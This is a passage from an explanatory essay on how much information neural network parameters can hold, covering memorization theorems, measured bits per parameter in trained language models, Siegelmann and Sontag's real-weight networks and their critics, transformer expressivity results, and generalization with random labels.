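| Constant, y = θ, with θ from 0 to 1 | The same at every x | About 12 bits |
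| Sine, y = sin(αx), with α from 0 to 2π | Grows in proportion to x | About 23 bits |
| Boué's formula with τ = 8 | Grows 256-fold from each x to the next | About 7,999 bits |

The last figure is easiest to derive with the number β, where α = sin²(2πβ). The output for sample k is sin²(2^(kτ)·2πβ), and its rate of change with respect to β is

2π · 2^(kτ) · sin(2^(kτ)·4πβ).

The Fisher information from all the samples is the sum of the squares of these rates, divided by the variance of the errors. At τ = 8, the last sample's rate is typically 256 times the one before it, so the last sample accounts for nearly the whole sum. With errors of size 2^(−τ), integrating over β from 0 to 1/4 gives about 2^(Nτ)/2.5 distinguishable settings, or Nτ − 1.3 bits. The first term of Rissanen's formula contributes fewer than 4 of the 7,999 bits, and the Fisher-information term contributes the rest.

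Writing the model in terms of β instead of α does not change the result. *Spherical Minimum Description Length* calls Fisher information a natural measure of distance between distributions because of this kind of invariance.

The calculation for Boué's formula is only a heuristic, because Rissanen's approximation requires a large enough sample and a regular model, in which the fit worsens smoothly around a single best setting. In Boué's formula, the fit has an enormous number of separate peaks, and the information per observation keeps growing. *Introduction to minimum message length inference* points out that the complexity is infinite for many other models. For Boué's formula, however, counting the datasets directly gives almost the same total without these assumptions.

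### Fewer parameters with more bits in each

A network can also pack data into the digits of its weights. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) proves that a ReLU network, whose units output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, can reproduce any labels on N given inputs with about √N parameters. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a million labels would need only about a thousand parameters.

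The saving comes from precision. A weight's bit complexity is the number of bits needed to write it down, and a network's bit complexity is that of its longest weight. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) restates the theorem and includes its bound on bit complexity, which also grows roughly as √N. Kajitsuka and Sato (2024), in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, note that multiplying the bit complexity by the number of parameters gives an estimate of the total bits in the network. In the example, a thousand weights of about a thousand bits each hold about a million bits, which is how many a million yes-or-no labels need.

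The construction resembles Boué's. It divides the inputs into groups and writes the labels of each group into the digits of one long number. The network finds the right group for an input, and its later layers extract the digits using a piecewise linear function that doubles a number and folds it back into range. The network is very deep and narrow, with about √N layers of 12 units each. Vardi and colleagues also give a version for shallower networks, which needs about N/L parameters at depth L.

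A ReLU network needs at least about √N parameters to memorize N labels, even with exact real weights, because the VC dimension of a network with W parameters is at most proportional to W². This limit is specific to ReLU networks as decoders, since Boué's formula can reproduce the labels from one parameter. Vardi and colleagues also proved that any network that memorizes N labels with fewer than about N parameters must have large bit complexity. With ordinary 16-bit weights, storing a million arbitrary yes-or-no labels takes at least 62,500 weights, and the number of weights must grow in proportion to the number of labels.

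These results assume that the inputs are not too close together. Without this assumption, memorizing any N distinct points takes at least (N − 1)/2 parameters, according to a 1997 theorem by Sontag that Kajitsuka and Sato cite. High precision in the weights can't make up for a decoder that fails to separate the inputs. Piantadosi's and Boué's formulas avoid this problem by accepting only whole-number inputs, which are at least 1 apart when distinct.

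Kajitsuka and Sato extended the result to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. About √N parameters are enough for a transformer to give one label to each of N input sequences, and the length of the sequences hardly matters. Labeling every token in N sequences of length n takes at most about √(nN). For a trillion sequences with one label each, the network would have roughly a million parameters, each about a million bits long. The theorem shows that such a network exists, but no standard number format could hold its weights.

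### How many bits trained models store

These theorems are about the best possible weights. Researchers have also measured how much training actually stores, and found a few bits per parameter.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small transformers from scratch on random data, so that only memorization could help the models predict it. They drew each token independently and uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried exactly 11 bits and each sequence of 64 tokens carried 704. They then calculated how many bits it would take to encode the training data using the model's predictions. The reduction from the data's original size was the amount the model had memorized.

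As the datasets grew, this amount rose and then leveled off. The largest model in the paper's table of capacities, with 6.86 million parameters, leveled off at about 25 million bits in a 16-bit format (bfloat16), or 3.65 bits per parameter. That is equivalent to about 36,000 of the random sequences. The models in the table averaged 3.51 bits per parameter in the 16-bit format and 3.83 in a 32-bit one. The paper summarizes the capacity as roughly 3.6 bits per parameter and calls its measurements a lower bound, because gradient descent may miss the settings that would store the most.

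In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured memorization of facts instead of random tokens. They generated biographies of up to 20 million imaginary people, with randomly chosen birth dates, birth cities, universities, majors and employers. Each person's facts, excluding the name, amounted to 47.6 bits. The biographies were in ordinary English sentences, but Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the information in the names and facts.

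When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, models from 1 million to 500 million parameters stored at least 2 bits per parameter at their best, and none exceeded 2.3. With 100 appearances, the best figure fell to about 1 bit. The experiments also included rounding the weights of trained models to shorter formats.

| Measurement | Data | Format of the weights | Bits stored per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
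| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens | 32-bit | 3.83 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens | 16-bit | 3.51 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts, 1,000 presentations | 16-bit | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts, 100 presentations | 16-bit | 1 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts, 1,000 presentations | Rounded to 8-bit after training | 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Facts, 1,000 presentations | Rounded to 4-bit after training | 0.7 |

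Every bit of the random sequences counts toward the total, whereas a model that learns biographies also uses capacity for English sentences, which Allen-Zhu and Li did not count. The amount of training also differs. Morris and colleagues trained each model on about two billion sequences, so a model with a dataset near its capacity was trained on each sequence tens of thousands of times. The difference in training may account for part of the gap, although Allen-Zhu and Li doubt that going beyond 1,000 presentations would have helped their models much.

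Neither figure holds for every model and dataset. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) applied the random-data method to small transformers with short inputs and found only about 0.785 bits per parameter. Capacity also depends on data quality. When Allen-Zhu and Li filled seven-eighths of the training text with biographies that appeared too rarely to learn, the capacity for useful facts fell 20-fold, with each useful fact presented 100 times. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced the drop to twofold.

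All the figures are well below the limit set by the storage format. One reason is redundancy, since many parameter settings produce the same mapping. For example, reordering the units in a layer, together with their connections, doesn't change any output. But this reordering wastes only a small fraction of the bits. A layer of 1,024 units has 1,024! orderings, which come to about 8,800 bits. If the layer has 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs, its weights take up more than 33 million bits at 16 bits each.

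Unused precision explains much more. When Morris and colleagues went from 16 to 32 bits per parameter, their models' capacity rose by only 9%. Allen-Zhu and Li removed half the bits from trained weights without a measurable loss. The later digits of these weights hold almost nothing that affects the stored facts, as one would expect from the information-theoretic view. Cutting the weights to 4 bits did cause a loss, so the earlier digits matter, at least with this rounding method. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that good 4-bit models may need to be trained at low precision too.

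Figures like these also limit how much of its training data a large language model can store. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens. It can memorize some passages, but to predict the rest it has to use patterns that many passages share.

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, used the link between facts and parameters to estimate the size of models whose developers keep it secret. Li reasoned that a model has to store each obscure fact, such as the year a small museum opened, because it can't be derived from other facts the model has stored. Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and scored 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The scores rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count,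 which let Li estimate a closed model's size from its score.

The estimates are rough, with a 90% prediction interval that extends about threefold in either direction, and a model that refuses to answer will seem smaller than it is. The estimates do not depend on the exact number of bits per parameter, because Li cites the range of 2 to 4 bits only as the reason to expect a relationship and takes the relationship itself from the open models.

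A different result from the same work is better evidence for the information-theoretic view. Among 100 open models with known release dates, newer models got no more obscure facts right than older ones of the same size, within the margin of error, but small models have improved quickly on reasoning tests. This fits the view because better methods can find a shorter way to represent a skill but not a list of unrelated facts.

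### How 26 bytes can change a model's behavior

Training a handful of parameters can make a model much better at mathematics, which may seem strange if each parameter holds only a few bits. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) added 13 parameters to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with 7.6 billion, and trained only the new ones. At 16 bits each, these take up 26 bytes. The model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, rose from 76% to 91%.

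The size of the gain depends on the baseline. In another of the paper's comparisons, the model scores 88.2% before this training, a figure taken from another team, and training 13 parameters raises the score only to 91.8%. The gain is clearer on harder problems. Across six mathematics tests, training 13 parameters raised the average from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two-thirds of the improvement from training all 7.6 billion.

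The method, TinyLoRA, leaves the original weights fixed and adds a correction to many of the model's weight matrices. For a matrix W, the new matrix is

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + v_uP_u)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V come from W and describe the directions in which W has its strongest effect. The matrices P₁ to P_u are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to v_u, and many weight matrices can share them. Thirteen numbers can therefore change billions of weights at once, but only in combinations that W and the random matrices determine.

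Thirteen 16-bit numbers contain 208 bits, so they can select one of at most 2²⁰⁸ updates. They can't contain the answers to the roughly 7,500 training problems, which would take about 7,500 bits even at one bit each. The ability to solve the problems must come almost entirely from the original model, whose weights take up about 122 billion bits. In the terms used for Boué's formula, the original model is the decoder and the 13 numbers are the stored digits. The paper on the 13-number update similarly suggests that the model already had the necessary knowledge and that training mainly changed its style, for example by making it write longer solutions.

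Several of the paper's results fit this explanation. Larger models needed smaller updates to reach 95% of their best performance. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models for the same performance, which would make sense if Qwen's original training had prepared it better. The paper notes that Qwen may have seen similar problems during that training, in which case part of the gain could come from recalling them.

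Accuracy also depends on the kind of training. The 91% came from reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several solutions to each problem and training makes the correct ones more likely. When the same 13 parameters were trained to imitate written solutions, accuracy reached only 83%. The paper's hypothesis is that imitation requires the parameters to store more information. With four attempts per problem, the right-or-wrong scores supply at most 4 bits per problem on each pass. A written solution contains far more, but most of it is wording that doesn't affect the answer, and a small update can't store it.

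One finding complicates the claim that extra precision is wasted. When the updates were very small, 32-bit parameters worked better than 16-bit ones, even in updates with the same number of bytes. Perhaps training makes better use of each parameter's digits when it has few parameters. But higher precision can also make training more reliable, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

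The number of bits in an update limits how many different models it can select, but not how much those models differ. A single bit could switch between two very different networks if the decoder contained both, so a fair description length has to include the decoder unless the receiver already has it. Allen-Zhu and Li ruled out a built-in dataset by testing their models on facts drawn at random after the architecture was fixed. The same test would work for TinyLoRA. If someone chose random yes-or-no labels after the original model was complete, a 26-byte update could store at most 208 of them, however capable that model was.

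## The case from computability: what exact real weights would let a network compute

The bit counts so far are for parameters with limited precision. In the computability view, a weight is an exact real number, and a network can use as many of its digits as it has time to read. *Analog Computation via Neural Networks* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1994) shows that such a network can compute exactly what a Turing machine can when all its weights are rational (ratios of whole numbers). Allowing just one weight to be any real number lets the network also compute mappings that no Turing machine can.

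### The network

The network is recurrent, which means that its neurons feed their outputs back to one another at every step. Each neuron holds a number between 0 and 1. At step t + 1, neuron i takes the value

x_i(t+1) = σ( Σ_j a_ij x_j(t) + Σ_j b_ij u_j(t) + c_i ).

The x_j are the neurons' current values, the u_j are input bits, and a, b and c are the weights. The function σ leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged, sets anything below 0 to 0, and sets anything above 1 to 1. Input bits arrive one per step, and a second input line signals when they end. The weights and the number of neurons are the same for inputs of any length.

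The theory deals with yes-or-no questions about strings of bits. A language is the set of strings for which the answer is yes, and a network decides the language if it gives the right answer for every string. It does so in polynomial time if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, such as n². P is the class of languages that Turing machines can decide in polynomial time.

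### A stack inside one number

A Turing machine has an unlimited tape, but the network has a fixed number of neurons. In *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*, Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) therefore stored the tape in the digits of the neurons' values. They split the tape at the machine's reading position into two stacks, which are lists that allow access only to the top item. Moving along the tape takes an item off one stack and puts it on the other.

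Each stack is a single number q in base 4, where the digit 1 represents the bit 0 and the digit 3 represents the bit 1. The stack 101 becomes 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 0.859375. The formulas below follow *Refined Kolmogorov Complexity of Analog, Evolving and Stochastic Recurrent Neural Networks* (Cabessa and Strozecki, 2023).

| Operation | Formula | Result for the stack 101 |
|---|---|---|
| Read the top bit | σ(4q − 2) | 1 |
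| Remove the top bit ("pop") | σ(4q − 2·top − 1) | 0.4375, the stack 01 |
| Add a 0 ("push") | σ(q/4 + 1/4) | 0.46484375, the stack 0101 |
| Add a 1 | σ(q/4 + 3/4) | 0.96484375, the stack 1101 |
| Test for an empty stack | σ(4q) | 1 (an empty stack gives 0) |

Popping is the digit shift from Boué's decoder, in base 4 instead of base 2. Boué's formula can only read its digits, but the network can also write digits by pushing, so it can use a number as working memory.

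The choice of digits matters because a neuron's response is continuous. In ordinary binary, 0.0111111 and 0.1000000 are very close although their first digits differ, and no fixed set of neurons could distinguish all such pairs. With the digits 1 and 3, a stack with 0 on top has a value of at most 1/2 and a stack with 1 on top has a value of at least 3/4, and this gap makes the top bit easy to read.

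The remaining neurons implement the machine's table of rules. Siegelmann (2003) reports in *Neural and Super-Turing Computing* that a single network of 886 neurons can compute everything a Turing machine can. A Turing machine can also simulate any such network, because the arithmetic involves only fractions. Both simulations are fast enough that networks with rational weights decide exactly the class P in polynomial time.

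The weights in this construction are simple fractions that need very little precision, but the neurons' working values need unlimited precision, because a stack of n bits takes 2n binary digits.

### Advice

Siegelmann and Sontag used an existing class called P/poly to describe what real weights add. A language is in P/poly if some Turing machine can decide it in polynomial time when given extra bits, called advice, along with each input. The advice must be the same for all inputs of the same length, and its length must be bounded by a polynomial in the input's length. It may contain any information, including answers that no program can compute.

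The rule about length excludes most languages from the class. Without it, the adviser could state the answer for every input, and every language would be in the class. There are 1,024 strings of length 10, so specifying an arbitrary language's answers at that length takes 1,024 bits, but an adviser limited to n² bits can give only 100. At length 20, it takes 1,048,576 bits, and the adviser can give only 400.

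Some languages in P/poly are still uncomputable. One example comes from the number h in the first section, whose binary digits record which programs halt. The input is a string of n ones, and the question is whether program n halts. There is only one such input of each length, so one bit of advice is enough to answer the question.

A network can get this advice from a weight whose base-4 digits encode the digits of h as 1s and 3s. The network copies the weight into a neuron and pops one digit for each 1 in the input. The last digit popped is the answer, and the process takes about n steps.

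Other advice works in the same way. The weight encodes the advice for length 1, then for length 2, and so on. The network pops bits until it reaches the advice for its input's length, then moves that advice onto another stack, which it can use like a Turing machine's tape. If the advice for length n has n² bits, a network with an input of length 100 has to read 338,350 bits but needs only the last 10,000. This is slow, but the total grows only as a power of n.

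The 1994 proof stores circuits instead of advice strings. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of AND, OR and NOT gates. P/poly is also the class of languages for which each input length has a circuit with polynomially many gates. Siegelmann and Sontag wrote the circuits for all lengths into one weight in base 9, using only even digits to leave gaps between the possible values. The digit 8 marks the start of each circuit. Sixteen neurons count the 8s until they reach the circuit for the input's length, and another part of the network runs that circuit on the input. The whole network has about 1,000 neurons, and only one of its weights depends on the language.

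With exponential time, the network can decide any language, given a weight whose ith digit records whether the ith string, in an ordered list of all strings, belongs to the language. This weight is Borel's number again, and the network decodes it. Finding the answer for a string of length n can take about 2ⁿ pops, because about that many strings come before it.

The same distinction applies to the claim on *Super-Turing Computation*, a web page from Siegelmann's group at UMass Amherst, that the model can solve the halting problem. It can do so in about n steps if the input is a row of n ones. But people would write a program's number in binary, and a 20-digit binary number can be as large as a million, so the network might need a million pops.

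No other network with real weights can solve the binary version of the halting problem in polynomial time either. For any computable language, one can translate the question of whether a string w is in the language into the question of whether a certain program halts, and do so in polynomial time. If such a network could solve the halting problem in polynomial time, every computable language would be in P/poly, but some are known not to be.

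Real weights also don't seem to help with search problems that are hard for ordinary computers. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, even if they are hard to find. Siegelmann and Sontag showed that if the networks could solve all of these in polynomial time, an infinite series of complexity classes called the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level, which they considered unlikely.

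### T steps use about T digits

The networks can do no more than P/poly in polynomial time because the number of digits that can affect the output grows only linearly with the number of steps. Rounding a weight introduces an error, and each step multiplies the error by at most a fixed factor LW, where L is the number of neurons and input lines plus 1, and W is the size of the largest weight plus 1. After T steps, an error of size δ has grown to at most roughly δ(LW)^T. The output is meant to be 0 or 1, so errors below 1/4 don't change the result. Keeping about T·log₂(LW) binary digits of each weight and each neuron's value is therefore enough.

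For a network with 1,000 neurons, two input lines and weights no larger than 9, this comes to about 13 digits per step. A run of 1,000 steps needs at most about 13,300 digits, and changing any later digit does not affect the answer.

If the network runs for polynomial time, only polynomially many digits of its weights affect the result, and these digits are the same for all inputs of a given length. They count as advice, so a Turing machine that receives them can simulate the network. This completes the proof that polynomial-time networks with real weights decide exactly the languages in P/poly.

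It also means that an ordinary computer can reproduce any finite run of the network exactly, using rational weights. But no single program can supply the right digits for longer and longer runs, and the network exceeds the power of Turing machines only in the limit, as run length grows without bound.

### Power depends on what is in the digits

An irrational weight does not by itself make a network more powerful. A network with rational weights could generate the digits of π, for example, so it would not need π as a weight. In *Computational Power of Neural Networks*, Balcázar, Gavaldà and Siegelmann (1997) proved that a network's power depends on the time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity of its weights, which is the number of bits from which a program can quickly reconstruct a weight's first n digits.

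| Digits of the weights | Languages decided in polynomial time |
|---|---|
| A fixed program computes the first n digits in polynomial time | P |
| About log n extra bits are enough to compute them in polynomial time | P/log (advice of logarithmic length) |
| A program computes them, however slowly | The computable languages in P/poly |
| No restriction | All of P/poly |

The third row shows that a computable weight can still be useful. Its digits might list answers that take a Turing machine an enormous time to work out, and the network could then look them up in polynomial time. But the network couldn't answer any question that no Turing machine can answer.

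There are infinitely many levels between P and P/poly. For machines with advice, Cabessa and Strozecki proved the sharper result that even one more bit gives more power. A simplified version of the argument uses counting. We list all the machines and allow f bits of advice for inputs of length n, where f is smaller than 2ⁿ. We then choose f + 1 strings of length n. There are 2^(f+1) ways to assign yes or no to these strings, but machine number n can produce at most 2^f of them, one for each possible piece of advice, so there is an assignment it can't produce. Choosing such an assignment at every length gives a language that no machine on the list can decide with f bits of advice, though f + 1 bits are enough to write down the answers.

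The same kind of count limits Boué's formula. Exact real weights remove the limit on how many bits a parameter can hold, but each gain in a network's computational power still requires more bits in the weight.

### Were the answers put in with the weight?

The computability theorist Martin Davis objected to the claim in the subtitle of Siegelmann's 1998 book that these networks go "Beyond the Turing Limit". Davis (2002), in *Precision and Turing-computability*, argues that the weights are in effect inputs, though Siegelmann does not call them that. If a network may have arbitrary inputs, it is no surprise that it can produce arbitrary outputs. The network with h as a weight is an example. As with Borel's number, setting the weight would require already knowing the answers, and a Turing machine with the digits of h on a second tape could give the same answers.

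Davis was replying to José Félix Costa, who had defended the model on the same mailing list. Costa argued that the inputs are finite and ordinary, and that the interesting result is the exact match with P/poly rather than the ability to recognize every language. He did not say that anyone could build such a machine. Costa and Davis don't disagree about any theorem. The match with P/poly is informative because it isn't obvious from the network's definition, but it does not explain where the uncomputable information comes from, which was Davis's complaint.

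Later results from within the field support Davis on this point. Zenil and Hernandez-Quiroz (2007) report in *On the Possible Computational Power of the Human Mind* that Davis also noted that networks with computable irrational weights recognize the same languages as those with rational weights. This agrees with the table above if running time is ignored.

Cabessa and Strozecki describe a network in which every weight is a fixed rational number except one, which switches between 0 and 1 over time according to some infinite sequence. This weight holds only one bit at any moment, but in polynomial time such networks still decide exactly P/poly. Unlimited precision is therefore only one way to supply the advice, and a network can do without it if it gets uncomputable bits from another source.

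A network can also get the digits of a real number from a biased coin, though much more slowly. Suppose all the weights are rational, but the network can toss a coin that lands heads with probability p, where p is an arbitrary real number. The network has to estimate p by counting heads. In Cabessa and Strozecki's procedure, each further binary digit of p takes four times as many tosses, the same rate as in estimating an ordinary statistical parameter from data. In polynomial time, the network can learn only about log n digits, so it decides a smaller class of languages, BPP/log*, which still includes uncomputable ones.

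### Siegelmann's reply about physical systems

Siegelmann accepts that nobody can build a system with infinitely precise constants, but argues that nature may have them anyway. The planets move according to the exact values of their masses and the gravitational constant, whether or not anyone can measure them. Rational approximations would give similar behavior for a limited time, but over an unlimited time the motion depends on the exact values. On this view, the network is an idealization, like other mathematical models that assume continuous quantities, and it describes what physical systems do rather than what engineers can program.

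The reply assumes that physical constants have infinitely many digits, which no measurement can confirm. Even if they do, the digits must also be useful. A resistance or a mass would very probably be uncomputable, as almost every real number is, but that doesn't mean its digits list which programs halt. If a random process with a smooth distribution sets the value, its late digits look like coin tosses, by the result of Herbst and colleagues, so they are poor advice for any particular question.

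Testing the claim would also be difficult. Any experiment ends after finitely many steps, and during those steps the network behaves exactly like one with rational weights. Even if a physical system answered a thousand halting questions correctly, some ordinary program would give the same answers.

Siegelmann argues that a network does not need all the digits of its weights at the start, because step q uses only about q of them. It could learn the digits as it goes, and she concludes that alternating between learning and computing has more power than a Turing machine. This works only if the learning draws on an uncomputable source, since a training program that runs on computable data can produce only computable digits.

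Siegelmann and Sontag were more cautious in 1994, writing that their work might be irrelevant to the brain because people often regard neurons as low-precision devices. They also suggested that limited precision might affect only what an observer can measure, in which case it would not be an objection to a model whose inputs and outputs are bits.

### What noise does

Siegelmann and Sontag describe the model as robust in a weak sense, because for any running time T, a small enough error does not change the answer. But the permitted error shrinks exponentially as T grows, whereas noise in a physical device stays about the same size.

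Like the drifting voltage in the previous section, a stack accurate to one part in a million keeps only its first digits, here about 10 bits. Popping the top bits doesn't recover the lost ones.

Maass and Orponen proved in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations* that analog noise, however small, reduces these networks to the power of finite automata. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states and no tape. It can check whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, since that takes only two states, but it can't check whether a string of any length contains equally many 0s and 1s, because the difference between the counts can grow without limit. So noise removes the networks' ability to simulate Turing machines, as well as any power beyond them.

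The loss is even greater with common types of noise. Maass and Sontag, in *Analog neural nets with Gaussian or other common noise distributions*, studied noise that can move a neuron's value to any point in a large part of its range. A network with such noise cannot recognize some languages that are trivial for a finite automaton. Their example is the set of strings that begin with 0. To recognize it, a network has to store one bit until the input ends, but noise may erase that bit at any step. If each step preserves 99% of the difference between the two cases, 0.004% is left after 1,000 steps.

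Siegelmann accepts these results but replies that the type of noise matters, since noise that acts like a coin toss leaves the power of real-weight networks unchanged. Such noise produces a clean 0 or 1 without blurring the neurons' values. The electrical noise in an analog circuit does blur them, so the results of Maass and his coauthors seem more relevant to an actual device.

Digital computers also have noisy components, but they tolerate the noise by storing each bit in its own component as one of two well-separated voltages, and by regularly restoring the voltage to the correct level. Adding memory therefore requires more components, but not more precise voltages. A network that keeps its whole memory in one number needs that number to be more precise as the memory grows.

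### Precision in transformers

The theorems about recurrent networks have counterparts for transformers. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it performs a fixed number of rounds of computation for each token it produces, however long the input is. It can perform more rounds by writing intermediate tokens and reading them back, as current language models do when they work through a problem step by step.

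Pérez, Marinković and Barceló proved in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019) that a transformer can simulate any Turing machine. Their proof lets the transformer produce as many intermediate outputs as it needs, one for each step of the machine, and use numbers of unlimited precision. The weights are rational, so the transformer can't compute anything that a Turing machine can't. The working values need the unlimited precision because they represent positions in a sequence that can grow without limit.

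In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) studied transformers with limited precision, allowing about log n bits per number for an input of n tokens. For a million tokens, that is about 20 bits, roughly enough to identify any one position in the input. They proved that such a transformer can decide only languages in the class TC⁰ if it has to answer in a single forward pass.

A language is in TC⁰ if it can be decided by a family of circuits, one for each input length, with polynomially many gates and constant depth. Depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Besides AND, OR and NOT, the circuits may use threshold gates, which output 1 when at least a certain number of their inputs are 1. These circuits can multiply and sort numbers.

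Siegelmann and Sontag had already linked recurrent networks to circuit depth by showing that a threshold circuit with depth proportional to T can carry out T steps of their network. A transformer's depth does not grow with its input, and with so few digits per number, a threshold circuit of constant depth can do the arithmetic in each layer.

A transformer that answers at once therefore has trouble with tasks that seem to need many steps in sequence. For example, it can't follow five cups through an arbitrarily long series of swaps and report where each one ends up unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, a class that contains TC⁰.

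Step-by-step output removes the restriction on depth, because each new token gives the transformer another pass through its layers. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that the gain depends on the number of intermediate tokens. For an input of length n, about log n intermediate tokens add little computational power. With a number proportional to n, slightly modified transformers can simulate every finite automaton, which is enough to follow the cups. With polynomially many, transformers can decide exactly the problems in the class P.

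The number formats used in practice do not get longer as the input does, so fixed precision is the more realistic assumption. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a fixed-precision transformer that answers without intermediate tokens can solve only problems in AC⁰. This class is defined like TC⁰ but without threshold gates, and it does not even include deciding whether a long string has an odd number of 1s. With polynomially many intermediate tokens, the class of problems the transformer can solve becomes P/poly.

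P/poly appears here because the theorem allows a different set of weights for each input length, with vectors that slowly get longer as the inputs do. As with Siegelmann and Sontag's network, someone has to supply the advice, but here it is spread over many low-precision weights across a family of transformers instead of being stored in the digits of a single weight.

Two results from 2025 concern a single transformer of fixed size and precision that must handle inputs of every length. Li and Cotterell's *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* shows that transformers that answer without writing intermediate tokens, and have no separate information about token positions, can express only conditions from a simple logic whose one operator for time means "at some earlier point". Li and Wang's *Constant Bit-Size Transformers Are Turing Complete* proves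 that a transformer that writes intermediate tokens can simulate any Turing machine if its context window (the text it can read at once) is long enough. The required length matches the amount of tape the machine uses.

Simulating a Turing machine therefore doesn't require unlimited precision. The transformer in Li and Wang's proof stores its memory in the text it has written, one symbol per token. For a language model, context length and the number of intermediate steps matter far more than the precision of each weight.

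All these theorems are about what a network could compute with some setting of its weights. An upper limit also applies to any trained network that meets the theorem's assumptions. For example, every float is a rational number, so no network that runs in ordinary floating-point arithmetic can decide an uncomputable language, however it was trained. We can infer much less about trained networks from the positive results. Siegelmann and Sontag calculated the weights of their universal network from a Turing machine's table of rules, and the proofs for transformers also use weights constructed by hand. The existence of such weights is not evidence that gradient descent would reach them, or that a language model has learned anything similar.

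## The case that training, not capacity, decides the mapping

If a function class contains every mapping, knowing that a model belongs to the class does not narrow down which mapping it computes. On the view that training decides the mapping, the main thing to explain about a trained model is therefore which of the possible parameter settings training reaches.

### How many mappings fit the same examples

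Suppose a network can express all 2¹²⁸ mappings from seven yes-or-no inputs to one yes-or-no output, and it trains on 64 of the 128 possible input combinations until it gets all 64 right. Those examples fix 64 outputs and leave the other 64 free, so 2⁶⁴ mappings, or about 18 billion billion, fit the training data perfectly.

For any input outside the training set, exactly half of these mappings output yes and half output no. Each additional example halves the number of mappings, but those left still split evenly on each remaining input. After 127 examples, two mappings are left, and they give different outputs for the last input.

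*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) uses this system to study which mappings networks tend to learn. For comparison, it includes an "unbiased learner" that picks at random among the mappings that fit the training data and does no better than chance on the unseen inputs. Only about 1 in 220 billion of those 2⁶⁴ mappings gets at least 58 of the 64 unseen outputs right. If a network regularly does that well, its capacity and training data cannot fully explain why.

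The argument depends on the function class being very large. If the class contains only straight lines, two examples are enough to pick out one function. Whether the argument applies to real networks therefore depends on how large their function classes are.

### What universal approximation leaves open

People often answer with the universal approximation theorem, which concerns networks with one hidden layer of units between the inputs and the output. If the units' response is continuous and not a polynomial, then for any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance above zero, some network with enough units stays within that tolerance of the function everywhere in the region.

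The theorem applies equally to every continuous function, including functions that agree on every training example and differ greatly elsewhere. For share prices, it guarantees that there is a network that fits past prices and predicts a gentle rise tomorrow, and another that fits them equally well and predicts a crash.

The number of units also depends on the target and the tolerance, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a network of a given size can approximate a given target. Furman (2026), in *Deep learning as program synthesis*, argues that the usual proofs amount to building a continuous lookup table, whose size grows exponentially with the number of inputs. He cites a 1989 result by DeVore, Howard and Micchelli that approximating every smooth function of d inputs to within ε takes at least about ε^(−d/r) parameters, where r measures smoothness. With r = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is about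 10¹⁰ parameters for 10 inputs and 10²⁰ for 20, ignoring constant factors. For a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, which has about a million inputs, the exponent is about a million.

This bound assumes that the parameters vary continuously with the target function. It doesn't apply to Boué's α, because rounding the samples makes α jump as the function changes. Furman concludes that the functions ordinary networks learn in practice can't be arbitrary and must have some structure that lets a network represent them compactly. He suggests that they are built from small reusable steps, as computer programs are. That would explain how a network of practical size can express a good mapping, but the network could still express many bad ones that fit the same data.

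### Zhang and the random labels

The best-known evidence that real networks have this freedom comes from Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They trained image classifiers on the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, first with the true labels and then with a random label on each picture, keeping the network, training method and settings the same. The table shows their results without random cropping or weight decay (which pulls the weights toward zero during training), two common techniques for improving accuracy on new pictures.

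| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy after training on true labels | Training accuracy on random labels | Test accuracy after training on random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer | 1.21 million | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

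With ten categories, guessing is right 10% of the time, so the networks trained on random labels had learned nothing useful about the test labels. Yet they fitted their training labels almost perfectly, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with the true labels. The networks could also fit images of random noise. On ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels.

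Each network has the same function class whether it trains on true or random labels, so its capacity can't explain why it generalizes only with the true ones. The random labels also required little capacity. Fifty thousand labels with ten possible values contain about 166,000 bits, or 0.1 bits per parameter for the small Inception network, far below the capacity of a few bits per parameter that researchers have measured in transformers.

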